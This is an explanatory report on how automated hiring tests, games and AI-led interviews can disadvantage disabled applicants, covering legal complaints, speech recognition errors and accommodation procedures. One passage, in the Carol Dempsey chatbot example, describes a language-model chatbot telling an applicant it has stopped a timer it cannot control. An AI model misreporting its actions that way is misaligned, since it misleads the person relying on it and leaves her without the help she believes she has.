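A cutoff would also reject some applicants by chance. When 322 people took Emotify twice, about two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.77. Under standard assumptions, the measurement error is √(1 − 0.77), or about 0.48 standard deviations. An applicant whose true ability is exactly average would fail a cutoff at the 40th percentile about three times in ten.

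Criteria says game-based tests have the advantage of being harder to fake because they do not reveal what they measure. This also makes them harder to challenge, because an applicant who does not know that a game measures how well she reads faces has no reason to ask for an alternative. For this reason, the EEOC advised employers in 2022 to explain what their tools measure.

### California's rules on automated tests

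The department that received the complaint enforces regulations on automated decision systems that took effect on October 1, 2025. The regulations cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Setyan Law, a California employment firm, says they cover video interview analysis, résumé parsers and programs that score applicants.

California's regulations state that a system measuring an applicant's skill, dexterity, reaction time or other abilities and characteristics may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and that the employer may need to provide a reasonable accommodation to avoid this. The state has not banned reaction-time games, and an employer can still defend one that the job justifies. But an employer there can no longer plausibly treat a game as a neutral measurement exempt from the accommodation duty.

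California's ban on medical and psychological examinations before a job offer can also cover automated tests, including questions, puzzles and games, if they are likely to elicit information about a disability. This helps the ACLU, which would not have to show that Emotify is a clinical instrument like the MMPI. It would still have to show that playing the game is likely to reveal something about a disability, which could be disputed because only 12 of the 99 low scorers in the example above are autistic.

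The state's rules apply to employers with at least five employees, compared with 15 under the ADA. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait, according to DCI Consulting (2026). For four years, employers must also keep records of their selection criteria, the system's data and the outcomes, so a rejected applicant who sues may be able to obtain the score and cutoff that her rejection email left out. Whether an employer tested for bias can also count as evidence. The rules therefore give employers a reason to find out how disabled people perform on a game before an applicant complains.

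### The complaint against Aon

Two years earlier, in May 2024, the ACLU had tried a different legal route. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate the consulting company Aon (ACLU, 2024). The complaint concerned ADEPT-15, a personality questionnaire; gridChallenge, a game-based cognitive test; and a video interview product.

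According to Legal Dive, the ACLU alleges that ADEPT-15 measures characteristics that are close proxies for autism and mental health disabilities, and that people with these conditions are therefore likely to score badly. One sample item concerns reading faces. Emotify tests that skill directly, whereas a questionnaire relies on applicants' descriptions of themselves. An autistic applicant who answers honestly may lose points that a more confident or less candid applicant keeps, even if the two read faces equally well.

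Consumer protection law let the ACLU challenge Aon, the vendor, directly, without first showing that the company was an employer or an employer's agent. Aon responded that its tools follow "industry best practices" and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening and reviews. Those reviews would help only applicants who reach them, which depends on whether the client uses the test score as a cutoff.

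The FTC complaint remains a set of allegations. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, listed it as pending in spring 2025. When the ACLU filed the complaint, related charges were also before the EEOC. If any of them rested only on disparate impact, the EEOC will have stopped investigating it by September 30, 2025, the deadline reported in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), because the agency has retreated from that theory. The deadline would not have applied to a charge that also alleged an unlawful medical examination.

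### How disabled people score on games

Games do not necessarily put autistic applicants at a disadvantage. *Examining the Use of Game-Based Assessments for Hiring Autistic Job Seekers* compared 263 autistic job seekers with 323 people from the general population on games testing memory, arithmetic and the ability to picture shapes from different angles. The two groups had broadly similar scores. The researchers deliberately chose games that did not require social skills, so the result does not support the use of a test like Emotify. It does suggest that an employer can measure reasoning without measuring how well someone reads faces.

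HireVue's *Hiring in a neurodiverse world* discloses that one of the researchers, Colin Willis, was a psychologist at the company, whose games the study tested. That is a reason to want an independent replication, especially because the participants were college-aged and may not represent older autistic applicants. A game could also seriously misjudge some individuals even when group averages are similar.

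Another vendor, pymetrics, lets players choose settings for ADHD, dyslexia or colour blindness, and promises not to share the choice with anyone. It invites people with other conditions to contact it. Developers seldom know who in their data is disabled, but a vendor that records these settings can compare the recommendation rates of people who used them with everyone else's. Equal rates would be encouraging, but only as evidence about people who received an adjustment designed for their condition. They would not show how applicants fared if they were afraid to choose a setting or had a condition, such as low vision, for which there was none.

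Such a comparison also needs to be made separately for each job. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants who use a setting. The software recommends 60% of them for the first job and 30% for the second, and recommends 50% of all other applicants for each job. Pooling the jobs gives rates of 45% and 50%, and the resulting impact ratio of 0.90 looks acceptable, but the ratio for the second job alone is 0.60.

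Fortune (2026) reports that pymetrics had measured bias by pooling applicants across all employers and positions. A Stanford-led team reanalysed 1,746 positions separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of them. Thirty percent of Black applicants had applied for at least one of the positions with adverse impact. The study did not cover disability. Each job would have fewer disabled applicants, which would make a gap harder to detect.

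Vendors' staff produce much of the research on these products, partly because they hold the data. For example, *Cognitive Science as a New People Science for the Future of Work* (Polli, Kassir and colleagues, 2021) has five authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. The reanalysis shows how much outsiders can add once they can examine results for individual jobs.

### When extra time makes a score fairer

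Testing specialists distinguish the skill a test is supposed to measure from the skills a person needs just to take it. The chart test is supposed to measure reasoning, but taking it also requires seeing a whole chart at once. Extra time makes a score more valid, meaning a better reflection of ability to do the job, if it removes the effect of being unable to see the whole chart at once without making the reasoning easier.

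The amount of extra time matters because Dempsey needs 65 seconds for each of 30 questions, or 32.5 minutes. Time and a half, a common allowance, would give her 30 minutes, which is too little to reach the last questions. Double time would let her finish with seven and a half minutes to check her work, which the norm group never had. Neither allowance is exactly right, but the spare minutes distort her score much less than the original limit, which kept her from answering 12 questions.

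The insurer might argue that the slower score is realistic because Dempsey would also have to pan across charts at work, but it would need evidence that the job requires reading them at the test's pace. The argument is reasonable for a job with constant deadlines measured in seconds, such as emergency dispatch. A data analyst usually has hours or days to produce a forecast, and Dempsey can enlarge a chart, redraw it or use the underlying numbers.

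Researchers can check whether a time limit is the obstacle by giving extra time to people with and without a disability. If only the disabled group improves, the limit probably kept them from showing their ability, but if everyone improves, the extra time may also be making the test easier. Zhang, Vreeker-Williamson and Hausdorf ran this comparison with 122 military trainees on a practice version of the Canadian Forces Aptitude Test and found that extra time raised scores whether or not the trainees had a learning disability.

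That result suggests that extra time can also help people without disabilities, but it does not show that the disabled trainees should have had less time. The limit may have been too tight for everyone, in which case an employer with no need for speed could relax it for all applicants. The longer limit would give nobody an advantage, and fewer people would have to reveal a disability to get a fair score. NBC New York quotes a researcher who found that disabled job seekers were very aware that asking for support tools discloses their disability.

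The evidence on workplace tests is limited, and much of the research on accommodations comes from schools. NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations* found only 13 studies from 2024 that met its criteria, and eight of them were dissertations. Vendors can sound more certain. The Predictive Index sells a cognitive test that normally allows 12 minutes for 50 questions, and it offers extended-time versions. Its *Cognitive Assessment accommodations* tells customers that most accommodations will not change the validity of the results. That is plausible for larger print, but the standard test allows less than 15 seconds per question, so speed is part of what it measures. A percentile based on people who had 12 minutes does not mean quite the same thing for someone who had longer.

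Extra time in Matching Faces may be enough for some disabled applicants but not for others. Under high magnification, Dempsey may not find both the face and the word within three seconds, and a longer limit could let her show that she reads expressions well. An autistic applicant may see both at once but find the expression hard to interpret. More time might help him a little, but his difficulty is with the skill the game is meant to measure. If the job does not require that skill, the employer should leave the game out of his assessment.

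## Recorded and AI-led interviews

An interview run by software can measure an applicant's ability to cope with the format as well as her ability to do the job. In a recorded, or asynchronous, interview, the applicant records answers to a fixed list of questions without a live interviewer. In an AI-led interview, software asks the questions and can follow up on the answers. Each format can lead to inaccurate assessments of different people.

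| Part of the interview | What the software does | Whom it may misread |
|---|---|---|
| Question delivery | Plays a voice or shows text | Deaf applicants if there are no captions, blind applicants if a screen reader cannot reach the text |
| Time limit | Allows, say, two minutes per answer | People who stutter, users of speech devices, blind applicants who need time to find the controls |
| Speech recognition | Turns the recording into text | Deaf speakers, people who stutter, people with slurred speech |
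| Turn-taking | Treats a silence as the end of an answer | People who stutter, users of speech devices |
| Scoring | Rates the transcript or, in some products, the voice or face | Anyone with a faulty transcript, autistic applicants with unusual intonation or expressions |
| Gaze and proctoring checks | Flag signs of possible cheating | Blind and autistic applicants, anyone with an interpreter |
| Summary for the recruiter | Condenses answers and scores | Anyone an earlier part misread |

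Time limits and automated turn-taking can both cut off applicants who need longer to answer. Suppose an applicant with cerebral palsy types her answers at 15 words a minute into a device that speaks them. A 60-word answer takes her four minutes, so a two-minute limit cuts it in half. An AI interviewer may cut her off even sooner if it treats a few seconds of silence as the end of an answer and moves to the next question while she is still typing.

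People who stutter can have the same problem during a block, when the speaker tries to say a word but no sound comes out. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for people who stutter, lists blocks as one of five types of stuttering, along with prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. Many people who stutter find that voice technology cuts them off mid-command, according to *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026). A button that applicants press when they have finished would be a simple way to prevent this.

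If Carol Dempsey has her screen reader read out a long question, the microphone may pick up the audio, and the transcript may then include the question as part of her answer. Headphones would prevent this if someone warns her before the recording starts.

### How often speech recognition fails

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and count the mistakes:

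word error rate = (replaced words + omitted words + added words) ÷ words spoken

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the leading transcription systems now get an average of about 4.4% of words wrong on a standard set of recordings. The best system gets about 2% wrong when people read aloud and 5% to 12% when they speak spontaneously. Interview answers are mostly spontaneous, so 5% to 12% is the fairer baseline.

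For people with speech disabilities, the best recent result is close to that baseline. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with speech disabilities. The winning team's error rate was 8.11%, or about 24 mistakes in a 300-word answer. Older error rates are far higher, such as a 2023 finding of up to 49% for severe stuttering, cited by Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić. But specialists built the winning system for such speech, and an interview vendor may use an ordinary one.

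An average can also hide complete failures, so an employer who knows that a system works for most deaf speakers can't assume it will work for a particular applicant. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) tested Amazon's Alexa on deaf people's natural speech. Alexa made no errors with half of the participants but could not understand two others at all. For the rest, error rates ranged from 0.61% to 30.91%. Commands to Alexa are simpler than interview answers, so an interview could produce more errors.

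Stuttering-like speech is also difficult to transcribe. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026), which was not specifically about people who stutter, found that software transcribed interrupted or repeated words and parts of words with 30% to 56% accuracy, and repeated phrases with 73% to 78% accuracy. However, speakers who often repeated words did not consistently have worse transcripts overall. Some of these mistakes may also be harmless, since a transcript that leaves out a repeated syllable can still preserve the answer.

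### How four wrong words can sink an answer

Suppose a deaf applicant for the insurer's data analyst job has to describe a problem she solved. She answers aloud: "Our claims forecast was not accurate in March. I checked the data, found duplicate records and removed them. The error fell by half." The transcription software omits "not" and writes "date" for "data", "moved" for "removed" and "era" for "error". The transcript has four mistakes in 23 words, an error rate of 17%.

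The insurer's scoring program gives one point for each of four things.

| What earns a point | What she said | What the software wrote | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real problem | "was not accurate in March" | "was accurate in March" | 0 |
| Its cause | "found duplicate records" | "found duplicate records" | 1 |
| A remedy | "removed them" | "moved them" | 0 |
| A result | "The error fell by half" | "The era fell by half" | 0 |

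She earned four points but received only one. If the software had instead dropped "our", "and" and two uses of "the", the error rate would have been the same, but she would probably have kept all four points. An employer therefore needs to know how errors change scores, as well as how many errors there are.

A language model might guess that "era" should be "error", but it is much less likely to restore the missing "not", because "our claims forecast was accurate in March" is a sensible sentence. *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a paper on captioning for deaf and hard of hearing people, reports that missing grammatical words and invented phrases are both common problems in speech recognition. A recruiter who reads "gave an unclear example" in the summary cannot tell that the transcript was wrong. Linking each statement in the summary to the matching few seconds of the recording would let the recruiter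 check it.

### Scoring words, voices and faces

A program that scores an applicant's words works from a transcript. It may look for certain topics, compare the answer with good earlier answers, or have a language model apply a list of criteria. The complaint against Aon described in the previous section concerns such a product. According to HR Dive, it alleges that the video tool picks out remarks that match traits in Aon's personality questionnaire.

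Some systems score an applicant's voice, using features such as pitch, pace and pauses, or their face, using expressions or eye movements. For most jobs, these scores are harder to justify than scores based on the content of the answers. Parkinson's disease can make a person's voice quiet and face still, and an autistic applicant may speak in a flat tone, but neither affects the quality of the answer. An insurer that scores the voices of applicants for an analyst job, for example, would have to explain why building a forecast requires lively intonation.

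It is hard to tell which vendors still score voices or faces, because there is no public register and applicants usually cannot tell from the screen. HireVue, probably the best-known interview vendor, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, write that many platforms now assess facial expressions and tone of voice, but they base this on earlier literature and did not inspect the products. Illinois requires employers to explain to applicants how AI will evaluate their recorded interviews and what general characteristics it considers. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned most software that infers emotions from faces or voices at work. Elsewhere, an employer would do best to have the vendor list every input to the score in writing.

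Scoring only an applicant's words removes one source of bias but leaves the transcription problem. The deaf applicant in the example lost three points even though the program never analysed her face or tone.

### Eye contact and cheating checks

Some interview products check for signs of cheating, such as a candidate looking away from the screen, a second voice or another person in the room. Employers have reason to worry about cheating, since Sakib and colleagues found 26 Reddit entries about using outside help in AI interviews, including language models to write the answers and AI voices to deliver them.

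Disabled applicants can trigger the same warnings without cheating. A deaf applicant may look away from the screen at her interpreter, who could also be flagged as a second person in the room. A detector for AI voices could flag the synthetic voice of a speech device. Dempsey leans close to the screen and moves her head to read it, and some blind people do not face the camera.

A cheating flag can hurt an applicant more than a low score, because the recruiter may stop trusting the rest of her application. Looking away is also weak evidence of cheating, since many people do it to think. A follow-up question would be a better check. For example, someone who removed duplicate records from a forecast can explain how she found them, even if she looks away while answering.

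The ACLU's October 2026 complaint against Criteria covers the company's video interviewing and proctoring tools as well as its emotion test. The ACLU argues that such AI can perform worse for disabled people and people with accents, though its announcement contains no error rates for Criteria's products.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The most detailed public account of a disabled applicant's recorded interview comes from D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked seasonally for Intuit. On March 19, 2025, the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, the legal group Public Justice (2025) and a law firm filed a complaint on her behalf with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division. The complaint alleged that Intuit and HireVue violated the ADA, Title VII and Colorado law.

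According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), Intuit had already used speech recognition software to check how closely employees followed their scripts on customer calls. The software gave D.K. low marks because it did not recognise all the words she spoke with a deaf accent. Her supervisors said they could not fix the measurement and moved her from phone calls to written chat. She later spent three tax seasons in a lead role, supporting a team of about 400 people, and received a bonus each year. In 2023 she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants, but she never heard of any action being taken.

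D.K. applied for promotion to seasonal manager in spring 2024, and Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. The invitation gave an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations. D.K. knew whom to ask only because she already worked at Intuit. She requested live captioning by a trained person. She did not request a sign-language interpreter because, in her experience, Intuit's interpreters could not handle complex tax terms. She also feared that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances.

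Intuit replied that D.K. could turn on HireVue's own subtitles. She says there was no such option when she started, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions, mostly on management scenarios such as dealing with an employee who arrives late.

Intuit rejected D.K. in August 2024. The following month she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". She believes HireVue's software wrote it, based on the return address and the generic wording.

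Both companies say the complaint is without merit. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

HireVue's response, if correct, would seriously weaken the claim that software misheard and misjudged D.K.'s answers. It would not defeat the claim about captions, because an applicant needs to understand the questions regardless of who scores the answers. The companies' records should show whether software transcribed or rated her interview. The complaint relies instead on general research, including a 2024 study in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. That research is a reason to investigate, but results vary too much among deaf speakers to infer from an average what happened to D.K.

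The accounts of the subtitles also differ slightly. The complaint says in one place that there was no option to turn them on, while D.K. (2025) writes in *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* that some of the content lacked them. In either case, she had to answer some questions without the captions Intuit had promised.

No ruling or settlement had become public by early December 2026. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact should not by itself end the case, because D.K. also alleges that she was denied accommodation, and Colorado can enforce its own law.

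### What applicants say about these interviews

Sakib and colleagues analysed samples from a collection of 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about recorded AI interviews. They had gathered these from 11 forums, and the material dated from January 2023 to March 2025. They then interviewed 17 people recruited through US universities, including two with ADHD.

One of these two relies on a listener's tone and expressions to stay focused, and had lost concentration by the third question. The other spent more time preparing how to act on camera than what to say. An autistic Reddit user had to keep looking at the lens but could not do so while thinking about the question. Another autistic user compared the experience to talking into a mirror with no reflection.

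The second interviewee with ADHD no longer tells employers about the condition, because the accommodations they offered either didn't help or backfired. Instead, this person asks to spread long interviews over several days and gives scheduling as the reason. If others do the same, an employer that counts accommodation requests will underestimate how many applicants need accommodations.

Interviews and forum posts are good evidence of how applicants experience and adapt to a process. They cannot show how often software rejects disabled people, partly because people with bad experiences have more reason to post, and they cannot show how a product works. One autistic Reddit user blamed repeated rejections on Workday's AI, which the user believed was judging facial expressions, eye contact and body language. The post does not establish that Workday does any of this, and Workday says its tools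 assess only job qualifications.

Some applicants told Sakib and colleagues that they forced smiles or sustained eye contact because they assumed the software was tracking them. An autistic applicant who does this may give a worse answer, even if the program scores only words. Employers could spare applicants this effort by telling them what the program scores.

Blind and low-vision applicants have given researchers less direct evidence about AI interviews. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 job seekers, seven of them employed, for about an hour each between June and September 2024. The participants talked mainly about résumé filters and inaccessible websites, and they often guessed at how the filters worked.

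The study does suggest why a timed interview on an unfamiliar website could be difficult. One participant read job advertisements with her phone's screen reader, then switched to a laptop with different screen-reading software to apply. Another said that ChatGPT had fixed its accessibility problems but might introduce new ones. Someone filling in an application form can stop to look for a way around a broken button, but doing so during a timed answer uses up the time allowed. The participants were relatively comfortable with technology, so other blind applicants may have more trouble.

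One woman worried that automated screening would reject her before she could explain how she does things differently. She could explain this in a conversation with a recruiter, but might not be able to in a recorded interview with fixed questions, even if she got that far.

### When software makes interviews easier

Some applicants prefer recorded or AI-led interviews. In research by Sakib and colleagues, one Reddit user would rather record answers alone than face a panel of four on Zoom, and another had done an interview at 2 a.m. in pyjamas. Others liked the structure and that everyone got the same setup. These features could help an applicant with social anxiety, or one whose fatigue or pain is worse at certain times of day. Fixed questions also leave a human interviewer less room to ask about a visible disability.

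Letting applicants correct the transcript could prevent some of the errors described above. Sakib and colleagues tested this in a mock interview with 180 people who had all done an AI interview before. Ninety of them, in three groups of 30, tried different ways to fix an answer. On a five-point scale, people who could edit the transcript rated their sense of control at 3.68, compared with 3.57 for those who could only record again and 3.49 for those who could do both. The differences are small, and the published description of the participants does not mention disability. But editing has an obvious advantage for a deaf speaker with a faulty transcript, because a second recording may produce the same errors.

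Answering in writing avoids speech recognition, but it does not suit everyone. In the Alexa study, 45% of the deaf participants found a touch interface with AI assistance easiest, while 35% preferred their natural speech. Typing can also be hard for someone with a hand impairment, or for a deaf person whose first language is a sign language. Letting every applicant choose between speech and text would help more people than replacing speech with text, and nobody would have to disclose a disability to choose.

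Field experiments suggest that AI interviewers can benefit applicants overall. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12% and the number of people who started work by 18%. Similarly, in the *Better Together* experiments, AI interviews helped employers choose finalists who were more likely to pass the last round.

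The headline results of both studies are averages across applicants, with no separate figure for disabled people. An average gain could easily conceal a loss for a small group. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, ten of whom have speech that the software cannot transcribe, and that human interviewers would make offers to one of those ten and to 99 of the other 990. If an AI interviewer made offers to none of the ten and to 112 of the others, total offers would still rise by 12%. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to recruit enough disabled applicants to compare their results under each kind of interview. They would also need to separate groups such as deaf speakers and people with ADHD, because the same interview might affect them in opposite ways.

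## From accommodation request to a fair score

A longer time limit, or a choice between speaking and typing, helps a disabled applicant only if she gets it before her score counts. The employer is legally required to arrange the accommodation, but the applicant usually deals with the vendor's software first. Her request must go through nine steps and can fail at any of them.

| Step | What should happen | Typical failure |
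|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The employer tells applicants what the test measures, how, and how long they have | The applicant discovers the time limit when the clock starts |
| Contact route | She can reach a person by phone, email or an accessible form | The only route is a chat window that her screen reader cannot open |
| Recognition | Staff or software treat an ordinary description of the problem as a request | The help desk treats it as a technical fault |
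| Deadline | Someone stops the test clock and postpones the closing date | The invitation expires while she waits |
| Transfer | The vendor passes the request to the employer the same day | The vendor tells her to contact the employer but gives no name |
| Discussion | The employer asks what gets in her way and what would help | She gets a standard offer that does not fit |
| Decision | Someone with authority decides quickly and explains any refusal | Nobody decides, and the employer fills the job |
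| Changed assessment | The vendor sets up the agreed version and checks that it works | An automatic email sends her to the standard test |
| Score | The employer holds her to the same standard of ability as everyone else | A label beside her score reveals the accommodation |

Notice comes first because people cannot ask to change something they don't know about. In 2022 the EEOC gave the example of an employer that rates staff partly on keystrokes per minute. A blind employee who dictates to her computer would get a poor rating without knowing why. If the employer told her about the measure, she could ask for a different one. Early requests also give employers the time they need to arrange interpreters or alternative formats, according to the EEOC fact sheet *Job Applicants and the ADA*.

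The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002), still on the agency's website, gives examples of what counts as a request for accommodation. An employee who reports trouble arriving on time because of medical treatment has made a request, but one who wants a new chair because his is uncomfortable has not, since he hasn't linked the chair to a medical condition. A relative, friend or doctor can make the request, and it doesn't have to be in writing. The employer may then ask the applicant to fill in a form, but it cannot ignore the original request.

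Under the same guidance, applicants can request an accommodation at any time during the application process. USA Hire, the federal government's own testing platform, is stricter. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) document *Standards applied in the accommodation process* requires applicants to ask before they begin a test. Anyone who starts without an accommodation has to finish that version and wait out the normal retest period before retaking it with one. Yet applicants often can't tell that a timer and a screen reader will clash until they try them together. OPM may want to stop people from getting a second try at questions they have already seen, but a different set of questions would also prevent that.

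A slow response to an accommodation request can amount to a refusal. In one of the EEOC's examples, a supervisor violates the ADA by doing nothing for two months about a wheelchair user's request for a wider parking space. In another, a blind employee waits three months for computer equipment, but the employer does not violate the ADA because no supplier can deliver it sooner. Both examples concern employees. Applicants have less time, because someone else may get the job if the employer takes even two weeks to respond.

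### Carol Dempsey and the chatbot

Suppose the insurer's assessment has a second part, with 12 written business problems of about 250 words each and a time limit of 90 seconds per problem. A sighted applicant who reads 250 words a minute has 30 seconds left to choose an answer. Dempsey listens to long texts with a screen reader set to 150 words a minute, so she needs 100 seconds to hear the problem. After two problems she opens the vendor's chatbot and types, "the timer runs out before my screen reader finishes".

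A poor reply would be: "Sorry you're having trouble! Please restart your screen reader or try another browser. Your assessment expires on Friday at 5 p.m."

An adequate reply would be: "I have stopped the timer, and Friday's deadline no longer applies to you. We can change the time limit or give you the problems in another way. Does the timer also cause trouble in the chart section? You don't need to tell me about your health. Ana Ruiz at the insurer handles these requests and will contact you by noon tomorrow. She does not score applications." Ruiz's phone number and email address would follow.

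The poor reply treats the problem as a fault, although the screen reader and the timer are both working as intended. Dempsey did not mention a disability, but most people who rely on a screen reader have a condition that makes reading print difficult. That links her message to a disability much more clearly than the complaint about the chair, though a lawyer for the insurer might compare the two. If there were any doubt, the chatbot could ask whether she needs an accommodation to complete the test, which the EEOC allows employers to ask every applicant.

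For the reply to be adequate, the software must also be able to carry it out. A language model can write "I have stopped the timer" when it has no control over the timer, and Dempsey would then lose her place while believing she was safe. A chatbot without that control should refer her to someone who has it.

The question about the chart section matters because its 20-minute limit is also too short for Dempsey. When Ruiz calls, they work through both parts. Time and a half would give Dempsey 135 seconds for each written problem, leaving 35 seconds after listening. That is too little, because a sighted applicant can glance back at a figure in the text, while Dempsey has to find the sentence and play it again. In the chart section, time and a half would leave her two and a half minutes short. Double time would be enough for both parts.

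Ruiz does not have to agree to Dempsey's first choice. The EEOC lets an employer pick the cheaper or easier of two accommodations if both are effective. In its example, a lawyer with a severe vision disability asks for someone to read documents to her and gets a magnifying device instead. The device is not an effective accommodation because she reads too slowly with it to keep up with her colleagues. If the vendor's software has no setting for double time, the insurer has to consider another way of testing the same skill.

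The vendor then sends Dempsey a new link with different questions and removes the two problems on which she ran out of time. She still has to meet the same pass mark as everyone else. An accommodation gives her a fair attempt but doesn't guarantee that she will pass. In another EEOC example, an applicant with paraplegia fails a typing test given in an accessible building, and the employer can then reject her.

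The insurer also shouldn't conclude that Dempsey would take twice as long to do her work. The EEOC tells employers to consider accommodations for the application separately from those for the job. It gives the example of an employer that violates the ADA by canceling a deaf applicant's interview because she asked for an interpreter and the employer assumed it would have to hire one full-time.

### Medical proof and who may see it

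Ruiz may ask for medical proof, because Dempsey's disability is not obvious from a chat message. She may ask only for proof that Dempsey has a disability and needs the change. A short letter from Dempsey's eye doctor would normally be enough. The insurer usually cannot demand her complete medical records or ask about her other conditions. If Dempsey refuses to provide reasonable proof, she loses her right to the accommodation.

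An employer can also discuss the problem with the applicant without requiring paperwork. Batiste, of the Job Accommodation Network, a federally funded advice service, describes an applicant with ADHD who arrives for a test, finds other people in the room and asks to take it alone. The employer finds her a private room and asks for no documents.

Some vendors are more cautious. Criteria's *Guide to Accommodating Accessibility Requirements* recommends gathering documents, for instance from a doctor, and PrevueHR, another testing company, gives similar advice. Requiring proof discourages false claims, but seeing a specialist can take weeks and cost money, while allowing 20 more minutes on an online test costs the insurer almost nothing. Demanding proof for such cheap changes is probably a mistake.

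Employers must keep medical information from an accommodation request confidential and store it apart from the personnel file. The EEOC allows them to share it with people involved in hiring who need it to make lawful decisions, and with a few others, such as government investigators. Ruiz needs to know about Dempsey's low vision. The vendor's technician needs to know only that she gets twice the usual time, and the person or program scoring the test needs only her answers and the pass mark.

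Sharing more than necessary about a candidate's disability could influence the result, since the language models that Wang and colleagues audited penalised, on average, candidates who reported a disability. A recruiter may also be biased without knowing it.

A request can reach the scorer by accident. The chatbot's transcript may go into the applicant's file, which another model later summarises. A record that she spent 38 minutes on a 20-minute test also reveals that she had extra time. Criteria tags the score reports of candidates who had extra time as "Extended", and recommends that employers note the adjustment and the reason for it in their applicant tracking system, the database in which they manage applications. This helps staff send the right test, but recruiters and ranking software may use the same database. A separate file that only Ruiz can open would serve the same purpose with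 less risk.

Even brief records of accommodation requests can do harm if they leak. In August 2026 the US Labor Department told employees that someone had sent a spreadsheet of these requests to a personal email address, according to Government Executive's *Data from Labor employees seeking disability accommodations impacted by 'internal incident'* (2026). The spreadsheet listed categories such as "low vision/blindness" and "mental health" beside the names of employees and their supervisors, though it contained no detailed diagnoses. An internal memo put the number of people affected at nearly 3,150 (Heckman, 2026, *Nearly 3,150 Labor employees seeking disability accommodations impacted by data leak*). The sender had permission to see the data, so tighter access rules might not have prevented the leak, but keeping less information in one list would have limited the damage.

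### What vendors publish about their procedures

Vendors differ most in what they let applicants change without asking an employer. According to HireVue's *ADA Compliance Steps*, an applicant can request more time through a link on the first page of the interview, and the steps do not include sending medical proof. But HireVue tells its customers they can turn this feature off.

TestGorilla, which sells tests and AI interviews, gives applicants 50% more time if they report a relevant condition while setting up the test. According to the company's *Accessibility and accommodations for assessments*, the employer never receives this information. In June 2026, TestGorilla stopped asking applicants whether to share it. Applicants who aren't fluent in the test's language get 20% more time, but the employer does learn of that.

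Criteria leaves the decision to the employer. According to Criteria's *Making Time Adjustments to Accommodate Accessibility Needs*, an employer has to ask Criteria to enable extra time on its account, and the only option is then 1.5 times the standard time. SHL, a large test publisher, lists possible changes such as large print and screen-reader support and tells applicants to arrange them with the employer. The pymetrics games, which Harver owns, have their own accessibility settings.

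| Vendor | What applicants can change themselves | Who handles other requests | Whether the employer learns of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Extra time, unless the employer has turned it off | The employer | Not stated |
| TestGorilla | 50% more time | The employer, with TestGorilla's help | No, if the change is the 50% |
| Criteria | No timing option | The employer | Yes, from a tag on the score report |
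| SHL | None stated | The employer | Yes, because it handles the request |
| Harver (pymetrics) | Settings for ADHD, dyslexia and colour blindness | pymetrics support | No, if the change is one of the settings |

Workday describes its support for screen readers, keyboard use and different kinds of colour vision. These features determine whether someone can operate the software, which is separate from accommodation. Dempsey, for example, could fill in an accessible form and still run out of time on the test that follows.

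HireVue, TestGorilla, Criteria and SHL do not commit in these instructions to a deadline for answering requests. They also give no figures on how many requests applicants make or how many succeed. TestGorilla promises to grant "all legitimate requests", but outsiders cannot check this without such figures. The available evidence of practice is mostly individual accounts, such as D.K.'s of the missing subtitles.

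Applicants can also easily get stuck because the vendor and the employer handle different parts of the process. HireVue's support staff cannot extend a deadline because the employer sets it, according to HireVue's *Your Interview Assessment Has Expired or You Need an Extension*. They cannot reset an interview either, and HireVue's *Requesting a Retake or Reset on Your Interview Assessment* refers applicants to the employer. Support staff do not give out recruiters' contact details, but HireVue's *How to Contact Your Recruiter or Hiring Company* suggests looking in the invitation email or at the bottom of the employer's website. Spark Hire, another interview vendor, also refers people to the employer, according to Tolan's *Accessibility, accommodations, and alternative interview methods*.

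This arrangement makes sense because the employer knows the job and has the main duty to accommodate. But it leaves the applicant to carry messages between two companies, and the employer will probably still be liable if the vendor ignores what the applicant tells it. Some employers have addressed this problem themselves. The *HireVue Applicant Reasonable Accommodations Process* from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gives applicants an email address for requests about the agency's HireVue interviews. According to OPM, agencies using the federal government's own recorded interviews can offer extra time or an essay-style interview.

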